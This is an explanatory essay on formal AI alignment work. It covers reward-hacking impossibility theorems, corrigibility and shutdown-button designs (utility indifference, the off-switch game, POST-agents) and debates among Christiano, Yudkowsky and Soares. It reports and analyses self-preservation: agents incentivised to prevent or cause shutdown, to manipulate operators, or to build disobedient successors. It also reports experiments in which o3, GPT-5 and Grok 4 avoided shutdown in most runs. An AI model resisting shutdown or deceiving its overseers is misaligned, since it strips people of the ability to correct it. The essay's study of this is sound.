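Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens. If a policy can be any way of behaving, including random ones, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats every policy as equally good. The argument is short for policies that can remember an earlier random choice:

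1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is indifferent to everything. Some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mixing these two, by following the best policy with probability λ and otherwise the worst, gives policies of every value in between.
3. Take any policy π. Suppose the first reward values it the same as a mixture with λ = 0.4, and the second values it the same as a mixture with λ = 0.6.
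4. Compare π with the mixture at λ = 0.5. The first reward ranks π lower and the second ranks it higher, so the rewards are hackable after all.
5. The two values of λ must therefore always be equal, which means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A separate proof covers policies that respond only to the current situation. It also doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly predictable.

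If the robot can choose from only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Developers can also avoid the problem by limiting how hard they optimise, or by using methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitating people.

The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats a tiny disagreement the same as a disastrous one, and it includes behaviour that training would never produce, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) addresses this weakness by defining hacking as optimisation that breaks a proxy's correlation with the true reward and leaves the system worse than the one developers started from. It also offers a method to prevent this, which a developer can use while accepting the 2022 theorem.

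### Broader claims of impossibility

More recent results cover other parts of alignment. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines post-training that makes bad outputs less likely but not impossible, combined with filters that have limited computing power. It also summarises work on combining many people's preferences, including a proof that no procedure can satisfy certain natural fairness and independence conditions together. A builder might next try a method that doesn't meet the conditions of these results, such as a system that cannot produce certain outputs at all.

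By contrast, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims to rule out nearly every alignment method, leaving "no computational escape routes". Its list includes debate, interpretability research, automated safety checks and Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a written set of principles.

This should make readers more suspicious of its premises. The case against Constitutional AI, for instance, rests on the claim that following a complicated constitution requires universal approximation, the ability to imitate any function as closely as one likes. A builder could deny this, because a system needs to follow its principles only in the situations it might meet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) has an almost equally sweeping title and cites further impossibility papers on safety certificates and filtering. With any of these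 papers, it helps to look for the assumption that a working method would have to violate.

### Barriers in the P versus NP problem

Complexity theorists have worked for decades on the P versus NP problem, and they respect results that rule out approaches to it. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

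In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered computers with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of one kind. They found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which it doesn't. Many standard proof techniques relativize, meaning they work the same way whatever oracle the computers have. A relativizing proof that settled P versus NP would have to give the same answer with both oracles, but the answers differ, so no relativizing proof can settle the question.

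Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in the 1990s. One way to show that a problem is hard is to find a property that no function computed by small circuits can have, and then show that the problem has it. They called such a proof natural if the property is quick to check from a complete table of the function's outputs and a large enough share of all functions have it. Checking such a property would be a quick test for distinguishing random functions from those that small circuits compute. Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute functions that no quick test can tell from random ones. If they are right, no natural proof can show that a problem is too hard for small general circuits.

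Although neither barrier shows that P versus NP is unsolvable, a researcher can check a new idea against them before spending years on it, and they describe what a successful proof must be like. ARC's nine features serve a similar purpose for ELK, and Christiano has compared worst-case alignment to P versus NP. But the oracles provably exist, while nobody knows whether a predictor with all nine features could exist. The theorems about preferences and proxies are closer to the barriers in this respect, although their conditions are easier to avoid.

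Around 1990, researchers got past the first barrier by turning logical formulas into polynomials, a technique that doesn't relativize, and used it to prove new results about interactive proofs. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended the idea of an oracle to include polynomial versions of its answers, and proved that methods like the polynomial technique can't settle P versus NP either.

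## Testing a formal design: proposals for AI that accepts shutdown

In the ELK game, builder and breaker argue about what training might produce inside a network that neither can fully describe. Designs for an AI that accepts shutdown are easier to test in one respect. Researchers usually write them as formulas for what an agent should maximise, so a breaker can calculate what an agent with that goal would do. Words such as "wants" and "expects" are shorthand here for how the formula ranks the agent's options.

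Almost any goal gives an agent that plans ahead a reason to avoid being shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off.

### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it should:

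- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

They first reject two obvious designs. One is to penalise deception, but the agent would still have the same reason to mislead people, and it would gain a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster because it burns bread.

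The other proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people.

To get a problem small enough for mathematics, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal goal, which is a first attempt at writing down what they want and may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal, which rewards shutting down safely. They need to combine the two so that the agent:

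1. shuts down if somebody presses the button
2. has no incentive to prevent a press
3. has no incentive to cause a press
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too
5. otherwise pursues the normal goal.

### Utility indifference

The simplest combination switches from the normal goal to the shutdown goal when somebody presses the button. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 0.1. The agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Disabling the button would guarantee 10, so the agent would give up as much as 0.8 to disable it. If shutdown were worth 20 instead, the agent would try to get the button pressed, and if it couldn't press the button itself, it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

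Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 works only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and its normal goal is suddenly worth 50, it again has a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore use a version of Stuart Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, which recalculates a correction for each action the agent considers:

correction = expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses − expected value of the shutdown goal if somebody does

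In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. The agent now expects 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if somebody does, so it has no incentive to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when told to, because by then the correction is a fixed amount that its later actions can't change.

But it won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. If maintenance lowers its utility by 0.01, the agent expects 9.99 with maintenance and 10 without it. This is true however much damage a broken button would cause. If pressing the broken button led to an outcome worth −1,000 under the shutdown goal, the correction would rise to 1,010 and the agent would still expect 10. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command, so the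 design fails condition 4.

Conditions 2 and 3 also fail, though less obviously. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. It would also remove an existing arm that pressed the button on heads. An agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed.

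The coin problem seems specific to this formula. It resembles a known flaw in one theory of rational choice, under which people should "manage the news" by doing things that would be good signs. Soares and colleagues think that a different way of calculating the agent's expectations might fix it. The neglected button is a more general problem. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of the normal goal until somebody presses the button will neglect the button, because a maximiser of the normal goal would. So conditions 4 and 5 conflict unless somebody specifies how much the agent should give up to stay correctable. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but its agent acts on false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

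Even with a perfect way of combining the goals, someone would still have to define the shutdown goal. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people if it shut down immediately, but taking the building down safely first would require it to keep running for days.

A builder could also deliberately drop one of the conditions, in this case condition 3. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control it would turn itself off instead of doing harm. The objection from 2015 is that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem isn't that serious.

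### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues wanted an agent with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; turn itself off; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human, who knows the true value and chooses rationally.

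| Robot's choice | If the plan is worth 10 | If the plan is worth −6 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is best because the robot learns from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. It also has no reason to switch itself off.

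The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 5 − 8*p* in this example, so the robot acts at once when *p* is above 3/8. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, even a 1% chance of a mistaken press makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that too much doubt is also a problem, because a very unsure robot will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful.

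### A robot with the wrong model

The proof assumes that the human's true values are among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case applies. The robot is programmed with a formula for these values, but there is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error, so that it reads the −50 as 54.

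A robot with the error always takes the risky action, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. An order to stop doesn't help, because the robot learns from it only which case it is in, and it rates the risky action as good in both. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The human can't gain more than 2 in any case, so the average result is negative whatever orders the human gives.

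Programmers could instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The human then orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, a faulty one will take it. Carey tries to fix this in two ways:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot shut down, but the working robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing.
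- A reward equal to whatever the robot would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the button costs slightly more. If avoiding it is slightly profitable, say because the robot can reuse the button's parts, the robot avoids it.

Keeping the robot exactly indifferent at every moment doesn't solve this, because its choice is then often undefined.

Carey's example does not refute the theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right model. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. It can be a feature, because a robot with accurate beliefs does at least as well by departing from mistaken orders. But people need a shutdown button most when something else has already gone wrong, possibly including the robot's beliefs, so Carey's objection defeats any plan that relies on the robot's uncertainty instead of a button.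 A sign error is one example, and he expects the same trouble if the robot's prior (its starting beliefs) is wrong. To be safe, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is too much to calculate.

He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small, checked piece of code. His own game shows why that is difficult. The hard-coded robot obeyed every shutdown order it received, but it could still avoid shutdown by making sure it never received one.

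### Theorems about interfering with the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which agents would interfere with a button, without assuming that they maximise expected utility. In his setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He proves three theorems:

- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one.
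- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

Suppose an agent prefers staying on, and the chance that its shutdown button is pressed is 10% if it does nothing and 5% if it interferes. Interfering then gives it a higher chance of the outcome it prefers. For this argument to hold, the agent's preferences must be consistent and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must also work out what it would do later before choosing what to do now, and must not care about interference for its own sake.

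Like the barriers in complexity theory, the theorems limit what a solution can look like. An agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley looked for conditions that developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would help solve the shutdown problem. At first glance, none clearly met both requirements.

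Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that one condition fails for many agents people might build. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than drop it, but drops it when he tells it to, because its preferences depend on whether somebody has asked. An agent that cares about human wishes could likewise prefer running to stopping, yet prefer obeying a request to stop over ignoring it. The request is also evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, as in the off-switch game.

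Thornley argued that developers would find it hard to train an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that this aversion needs separate training only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people begging it to stop. Thorstad disputes whether the proofs apply to real systems, not the proofs themselves. The reply doesn't cover agents that learn to care about the wrong things, which are the kind Thornley has in mind.

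Experiments so far don't settle whether AI models will resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to allow shutdown cut the figure to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply, so some of it may have been confusion about which instruction took priority. No harmful outcome depended on the shutdown in any of these tests.

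Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. If the agent would choose shutdown under one of these goals, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of some state that the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal. Under the new goal, the agent prefers to stay on if it is patient enough. The new goal fits the training data just as well, so it is just as likely. With nine such states to swap, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of choosing shutdown.

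The argument depends on the assumption of equal likelihood, which resembles the indifference between equally good agents in the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in training. His objection defeats the formalisation but leaves open the informal worry that training includes too few requests to shut down.

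### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley then chose to violate one condition of his theorems, that ties are fragile. When ties are fragile, an agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one will prefer the long run after any small improvement to it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents whose ties aren't fragile. People have such preferences too. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, and no single scale of numbers can represent them.

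POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many lives of equal length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Having no preference between two lives means only that the agent chooses between them at random.

With some further conditions, Thornley derives an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring the chances of different lengths of life. Suppose an agent that likes paperclips makes 10 in a short life and 100 in a long one, with an even chance of each. By giving up one paperclip, it can raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary maximiser expects 55 paperclips if it does nothing and 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9 = 90 if it gives up the paperclip, so it gives up the paperclip. The POST-agent treats the chances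 as fixed at one half, compares 55 with 54, and refuses. The proposal is attractive because the agent refuses even though making paperclips is a bad goal. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

Developers can train an agent to choose randomly between lives of different lengths by lowering its reward when it repeatedly picks the same length, while preventing it from seeing its earlier picks. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this training from simple agents to deep reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thorstad reports that the reinforcement-learning agents, which collected coins in small grid worlds, came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and usefulness.

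Critics have raised at least three objections:

- *Money pumps.* An agent with incomplete preferences might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. It might notice the risk and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a developer only needs it to be possible.
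- *Other agents.* A POST-agent might build successors that do resist shutdown. Defenders reply that it would pay nothing to hide them, so people would probably notice. The reply seems weaker than it sounds, because the agent may also have no reason to pay for making its successors obedient, which is how utility indifference failed.
- *Lost performance.* Thorstad points out that an agent neutral about length will pass up valuable chances to keep working.

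The third objection is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a short run lets the agent collect 1 coin, and pressing a button extends the run so it can collect *n*. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets *n* coins. A POST-agent presses it half the time and averages (*n* + 1)/2, which is 1.5 coins when *n* is 2 and 50.5 when *n* is 100. It still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of "useful".

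A better measure would fix the scoring but would not remove the loss, which comes from the neutrality that makes the agent safe. Whether this rules out the proposal depends on how often an agent must extend its own operation to do good work. Developers could often extend it themselves, and would then lose little. The loss is largest for agents that work alone for long periods, because nobody is there to decide whether to extend their operation.

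### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, since an agent resists correction when correction threatens its other goals. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Harms also hoped that developers could recover from getting the design slightly wrong, because a mostly corrigible AI would help them find and fix the remaining flaws.

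He turned the idea into a formula for a person's power. The formula takes a set of values and compares how well things go, by those values, when the person's instructions express them and when the instructions express another set drawn at random. The person's power is the difference. In 2025, he found that maximising this quantity could lead an AI to ruin the world.

The reason is the minus sign in the formula. Suppose an outcome that suits a set of values scores 10 by those values, one that suits other values scores 0, and a ruined world scores −100. An obedient AI scores 10 − 0 = 10. Another AI checks whether a person's instructions match their values, obeys if they don't, and ruins the world if they do. The first half of the formula covers a person whose instructions don't match their values, so this AI obeys and scores 10. The second half covers a person whose instructions do match, so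 the AI scores −100. The formula subtracts the second score from the first, giving 10 − (−100) = 110. People's instructions usually do match their values, so in practice this AI would usually ruin the world.

Harms considered dropping the subtraction, but an AI might then respond to a vague instruction by gathering power on behalf of whatever people typically value, which isn't corrigible. He discarded the formula but kept it as a cautionary tale, noting that none of the other researchers who read it seemed to have spotted the problem.

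That refutation applies only to the formula, but two more of his criticisms apply to the plan itself. The plan relies on developers correcting a near miss step by step, which assumes that small changes to a network make small changes to its corrigibility, and they may not. Developers also learn what to fix from visible signs of trouble, and each fix may remove the signs without removing the trouble. Harms still thinks that corrigibility is the right target, but now expects testing to help much less without a better theory of how minds work. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal and that he was looking for collaborators.

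### Giving up a single score

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the results of Soares and colleagues. It considers environments in which an agent can either shut down and receive zero reward from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it always receives more than twice the normal maximum. It proves that no single stream of reward can make an agent that maximises the total meet all five conditions for corrigibility in all such environments. It proposes instead giving the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only when choosing among options that do equally well on safety.

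*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recommends a similar change, along with the uncertainty of the off-switch game and the incomplete preferences of POST. Utilities are non-Archimedean when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

A strict order avoids the problem that defeated utility indifference, because an agent that ranks a working button above its task would give up 0.01 to maintain the button. But it might also give up everything it has. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what, since it could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Carey's sign error could also occur in the highest-priority reward, and no lower-priority reward could outweigh it.

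The refutations have changed what builders propose. The conflict between conditions 4 and 5 applies to every agent that behaves as if its button didn't exist, and Thornley's theorems cover a wide class of agents that nobody has designed yet. A builder can no longer propose a single fixed score and hope that careful balancing will make the agent leave its button alone. These results don't rule out a corrigible agent, and POST and ranked rewards both remain open. Researchers can make this progress partly because the proposals are precise. Harms, for example, could find the error in his formula only because he had written the formula down.

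## Criticising a plan too vague to refute

Most alignment plans are much less precise than Harms's formula. A plan might be to build truthful AI, or to use many weak AIs to supervise a strong one, with the training procedure left for later. A breaker can't calculate what such a plan would produce, and any counterexample may apply to a version the plan's author didn't intend.

People still criticise plans that are too vague to refute, mostly in essays and comment threads, because researchers have to decide whether to work on them for years. The criticisms are often vague too, so it is worth asking what would have shown each critic wrong.

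### Yudkowsky's challenge to capability amplification

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published a challenge by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its researchers, to a plan of Christiano's called capability amplification. Christiano's replies appeared alongside it. The plan goes roughly like this:

1. A person answers hard questions with help from many copies of a weak AI, each of which handles a small piece.
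2. Developers train a new AI to imitate the answers of the whole group, so that one fast model replaces it.
3. The new AI takes the place of the weak one, and the process starts again.

If the first AI is aligned and no round spoils this, the last one should be aligned and far more capable.

Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he couldn't find a version of the plan in which everything worked at once, because Christiano's answer to one objection seemed to make another worse. Imitation is an example. If you reward an AI for writing a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, you can check that the program solves them, but you can't easily check that it doesn't also make the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. An AI that exactly imitated a trustworthy person would avoid this, because its programs would contain only what that person would have put there. But exact imitation takes more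 ability than matching the person does, just as it is harder to build a machine that plays Go indistinguishably from a particular master than one that beats him. Developers would therefore need an extremely powerful AI before they could start. Looser imitation would take less ability, but it wouldn't guarantee that the programs contained nothing extra.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that a smarter AI could inspect a weaker one's reasoning for hidden side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations in which an AI was likely to behave badly. He said that if somebody convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

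He had also asked Yudkowsky to name a task that the plan couldn't manage. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. Each agent in the group would run for only one day, because developers couldn't collect enough training examples if each run took a month. If the agents started the day knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the end of it, Yudkowsky didn't see how any number of them could invent a technique that none had time to understand, unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program that did understand it. Their good intentions wouldn't help then, because none of them could tell whether the group was using the technique for good or evil. He compared this to John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering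 questions in Chinese. The room may understand the language, but the man doesn't, so he can't make it say what he wants.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he wants to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds of optimisation. He said one way to settle the disagreement would be to "actually run the experiment". Machine learning systems in 2018 were nowhere near able to invent new algorithms, so he first wanted Yudkowsky to say which simpler tasks would be hard enough to count as a test.

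This turns a sweeping disagreement into a fairly narrow one about whether people can split difficult thinking into pieces that take a day and that each worker understands. Yudkowsky would have been wrong if a group of such workers had done something comparable.

Another part of the exchange shows how a good argument against a loose plan can fail to refute it. Christiano had suggested training a million AIs to predict what a person would say, and discarding those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky estimated how much human work this might take. Suppose a dishonest predictor gives a one-in-a-million chance to harmful messages that no honest person would send. It then has to lower the probability of everything else by one part in a million, so each comparison with a real person multiplies its odds of being honest by 0.999999. After a million comparisons, the odds have fallen by a factor of about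 2.7, and after seven million by about 1,000. But with a million predictors, some dishonest ones will get lucky, so he estimated that it would take 14 million comparisons. Each takes a person a day, so the total is about 38,000 years of work.

Christiano thought cleverer mathematics would reduce this to a handful of comparisons per bad predictor. By then he had also become pessimistic about the idea, and said he had offered it only as one of three possible approaches. The calculation may be right without refuting the plan, because the plan never depended on that part.

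Yudkowsky finished by listing what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the plan:

- Developers could build AIs capable of the imitation before some other AI caused a catastrophe.
- People's good qualities would survive imperfect imitation, and also survive imperfect imitation of whole groups of imitators.
- Such groups would be capable enough to prevent a catastrophe, and their members' good intentions would govern what the group did.
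- Developers could either trust the AI that does the imitating or combine many untrusted ones safely. The combination would have to run perhaps 20 times slower than an ordinary AI, rather than a million times slower, and get by with a realistic number of trustworthy people.

Christiano called the difficulties legitimate, but he didn't understand why Yudkowsky seemed to think they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He expected most of them to arise for any other approach too. Yudkowsky still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

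### A criticism of almost every plan

Four years later, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He would settle for an AI that could carry out some enormous feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that people could manage it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he worried that developers must succeed the first time they run a dangerously capable AI, because a failure would kill them before they could learn from it.

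A list like this can't name a flaw in each plan, so it relies on claims about the situation that all plans face. One of these claims seems unusually easy to refute. Yudkowsky thinks that somebody will have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could do this. Naming one way that such a weak AI could do it would prove him wrong, but he said that people had looked and nobody had succeeded.

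Yudkowsky also argues that developers can't train an AI on lethal mistakes, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. He thinks this alone defeats many proposals whose authors have never sketched which outputs they would train on. A commenter replied that developers can keep the jump small by raising the stakes and the AI's independence a little at a time, and by using each AI to help supervise the next before giving it any power.

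Yudkowsky's list already contains a partial answer, which is that some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its programmers, may not show up until an AI is dangerous. Researchers could try to provoke these problems early, in weaker systems, but they would have to foresee all of the lethal ones, reproduce them, and find remedies that still worked later. If remedies kept working from each generation of AI to the next, that would count against his view. He could still say that the step that matters hadn't come yet, so this evidence would persuade people only gradually.

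### Soares on plans that miss the hard part

Nate Soares, who led the 2015 work on corrigibility, reviewed research plans one by one in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He judged each plan by whether it addressed one difficulty, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI's abilities to start working, quite suddenly, in many areas it wasn't trained for, while its alignment fails to keep up. He compares this to human evolution, where natural selection gave people drives that led them to have children, which worked until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

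The table gives his objection to some of the plans, and the kind of answer that would meet it.

| Plan | Soares's objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful | Nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI pointed at any goal, even one as simple as making diamonds | A reason why truthfulness would survive the turn when other goals wouldn't |
| Train a reporter alongside the AI, as in ELK | The AI may gain abilities by means other than gradient descent, and form concepts that the reporter can't read | A reporter that keeps up with the AI and stays honest while doing so |
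| Build many narrow AI services | Either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them contains a general AI | A set of narrow services that could end the danger in time |
| Reward what people value at every step of training | Much of the AI's ability may come from elsewhere, as much of ours comes from culture and not from our genes | Evidence that AI systems gain nearly all their abilities in training |

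Soares mostly asks whether a plan would remove the sharp left turn if it did everything its author hoped, whereas a counterexample tries to show that the plan would fail. Wentworth, for example, suspects that facts about the world determine a common format for concepts, which people could learn and use to read an AI's concepts. Soares thinks this is probably wrong but gives the plan credit because success would solve a large part of the problem. By his count, at least nine approaches assumed the problem away or tried to go round it, while about three that MIRI supported were attacking a piece of it, along with Wentworth's and perhaps the most ambitious work on reading networks' internals.

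The count depends heavily on whether he understood the plans. He wrote most of the essay as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them, and didn't check most of the conversations with the real researchers because doing so was slowing him down.

Soares did say how he might change his mind. He suggested that he and the optimists each write a list of training techniques, so that he could explain why each would fail or find one that surprised him. Experiments would help less. Some people had told him that if he was right, teaching language models to answer ethical questions would turn out to be mysteriously hard. He replied that his view doesn't predict this, or much more advance evidence of any kind. He may be right, but that leaves a builder with nothing to test, and progress on present-day models can't count against his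 view.

### Christiano and Wentworth on concreteness

In a reply under the essay, Christiano wrote that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, work on those, and avoid becoming too pessimistic about a direction until they can see where it gets stuck. He thought the sharp left turn didn't meet this standard because Soares hadn't explained what the new abilities would look like inside the AI, or why existing methods would fail to cover them. To Christiano, the complaint that an AI's concepts might become unreadable amounted to little more than a statement that ELK might be unsolvable.

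To show what he was asking for, he described ways in which an AI might gain abilities without gradient descent supplying them directly:

- It might search internally for ideas that fit the data or strategies that work.
- Some patterns of thought might take over its behaviour because they are good at gaining influence, much as in natural selection.
- It might work out how to think better.
- It might adopt new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own.

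Christiano thought some of these problems were real but none were fatal. For instance, if alignment had worked up to that point, an AI looking for better ways to think would also try to keep those ways aligned. The AI might fail, and he compared its position to that of future people who will have to handle new technology themselves.

John Wentworth thought this method would miss the point whenever the hard part is finding a faithful way to make the problem concrete. In his view, researchers who look at many failed strategies soon notice similar obstacles recurring. They should then compare the failures and try to formalise what they have in common. Until they manage it, they should mostly ignore strategies that don't address the obstacle, with an occasional spot check. Disregarding the pattern because nobody has formalised it yet would be like having no opinion on an updated covid vaccine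 until the final clinical trial. He also thought that fixing only the failures people can name would produce strategies that ignore unknown ones, which he called the opposite of a security mindset.

Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal. He wants critics to be able to give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and point to where it appears in a plan. He accepted that recurring failures can reveal a deeper problem, and said ARC works in much the same way. But he didn't think anyone had arrived at the sharp left turn that way, because existing strategies fail for more basic reasons, such as people being too easy to fool for debate to work. In his view, no set of strategies had overcome all the concrete difficulties and then failed because of the sharp left turn.

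He illustrated the disagreement with a parable, which he admitted wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view. A cryptographer notices that existing schemes for secure communication are open to an attacker who sits between two people and intercepts their messages. She proposes a better way of distributing keys, which would stop this attack. A sceptic tells her that she has missed the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. He says that by working on known risks she is ignoring the unknown ones, and that somebody with a true security mindset wouldn't fiddle around the edges like this.

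Christiano argues that the cryptographer is making progress even though her keys won't solve security. He thinks that people with a security mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks, and that anyone who sees a deeper pattern should be able to demonstrate it in a particular case. One commenter wanted to add a third character, an engineer building a quantum computer that could break schemes that look sound. The danger would then lie in an assumption that neither of the other two characters had examined. This revives part of Wentworth's worry, although the engineer can at least say what the machine would do.

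The next reply, apparently by Wentworth, was "I basically buy it". But elsewhere in the discussion he still maintained that Christiano was throwing away useful evidence. Another commenter had objected that someone following Wentworth's advice could spend unlimited time formalising a part of the problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth said they would have two chances to discover this, because the failures might show no pattern, or the pattern might fail to hold when they tried to formalise it. The commenter wasn't sure that formalising and finding examples were so different, since each can be a step towards the other.

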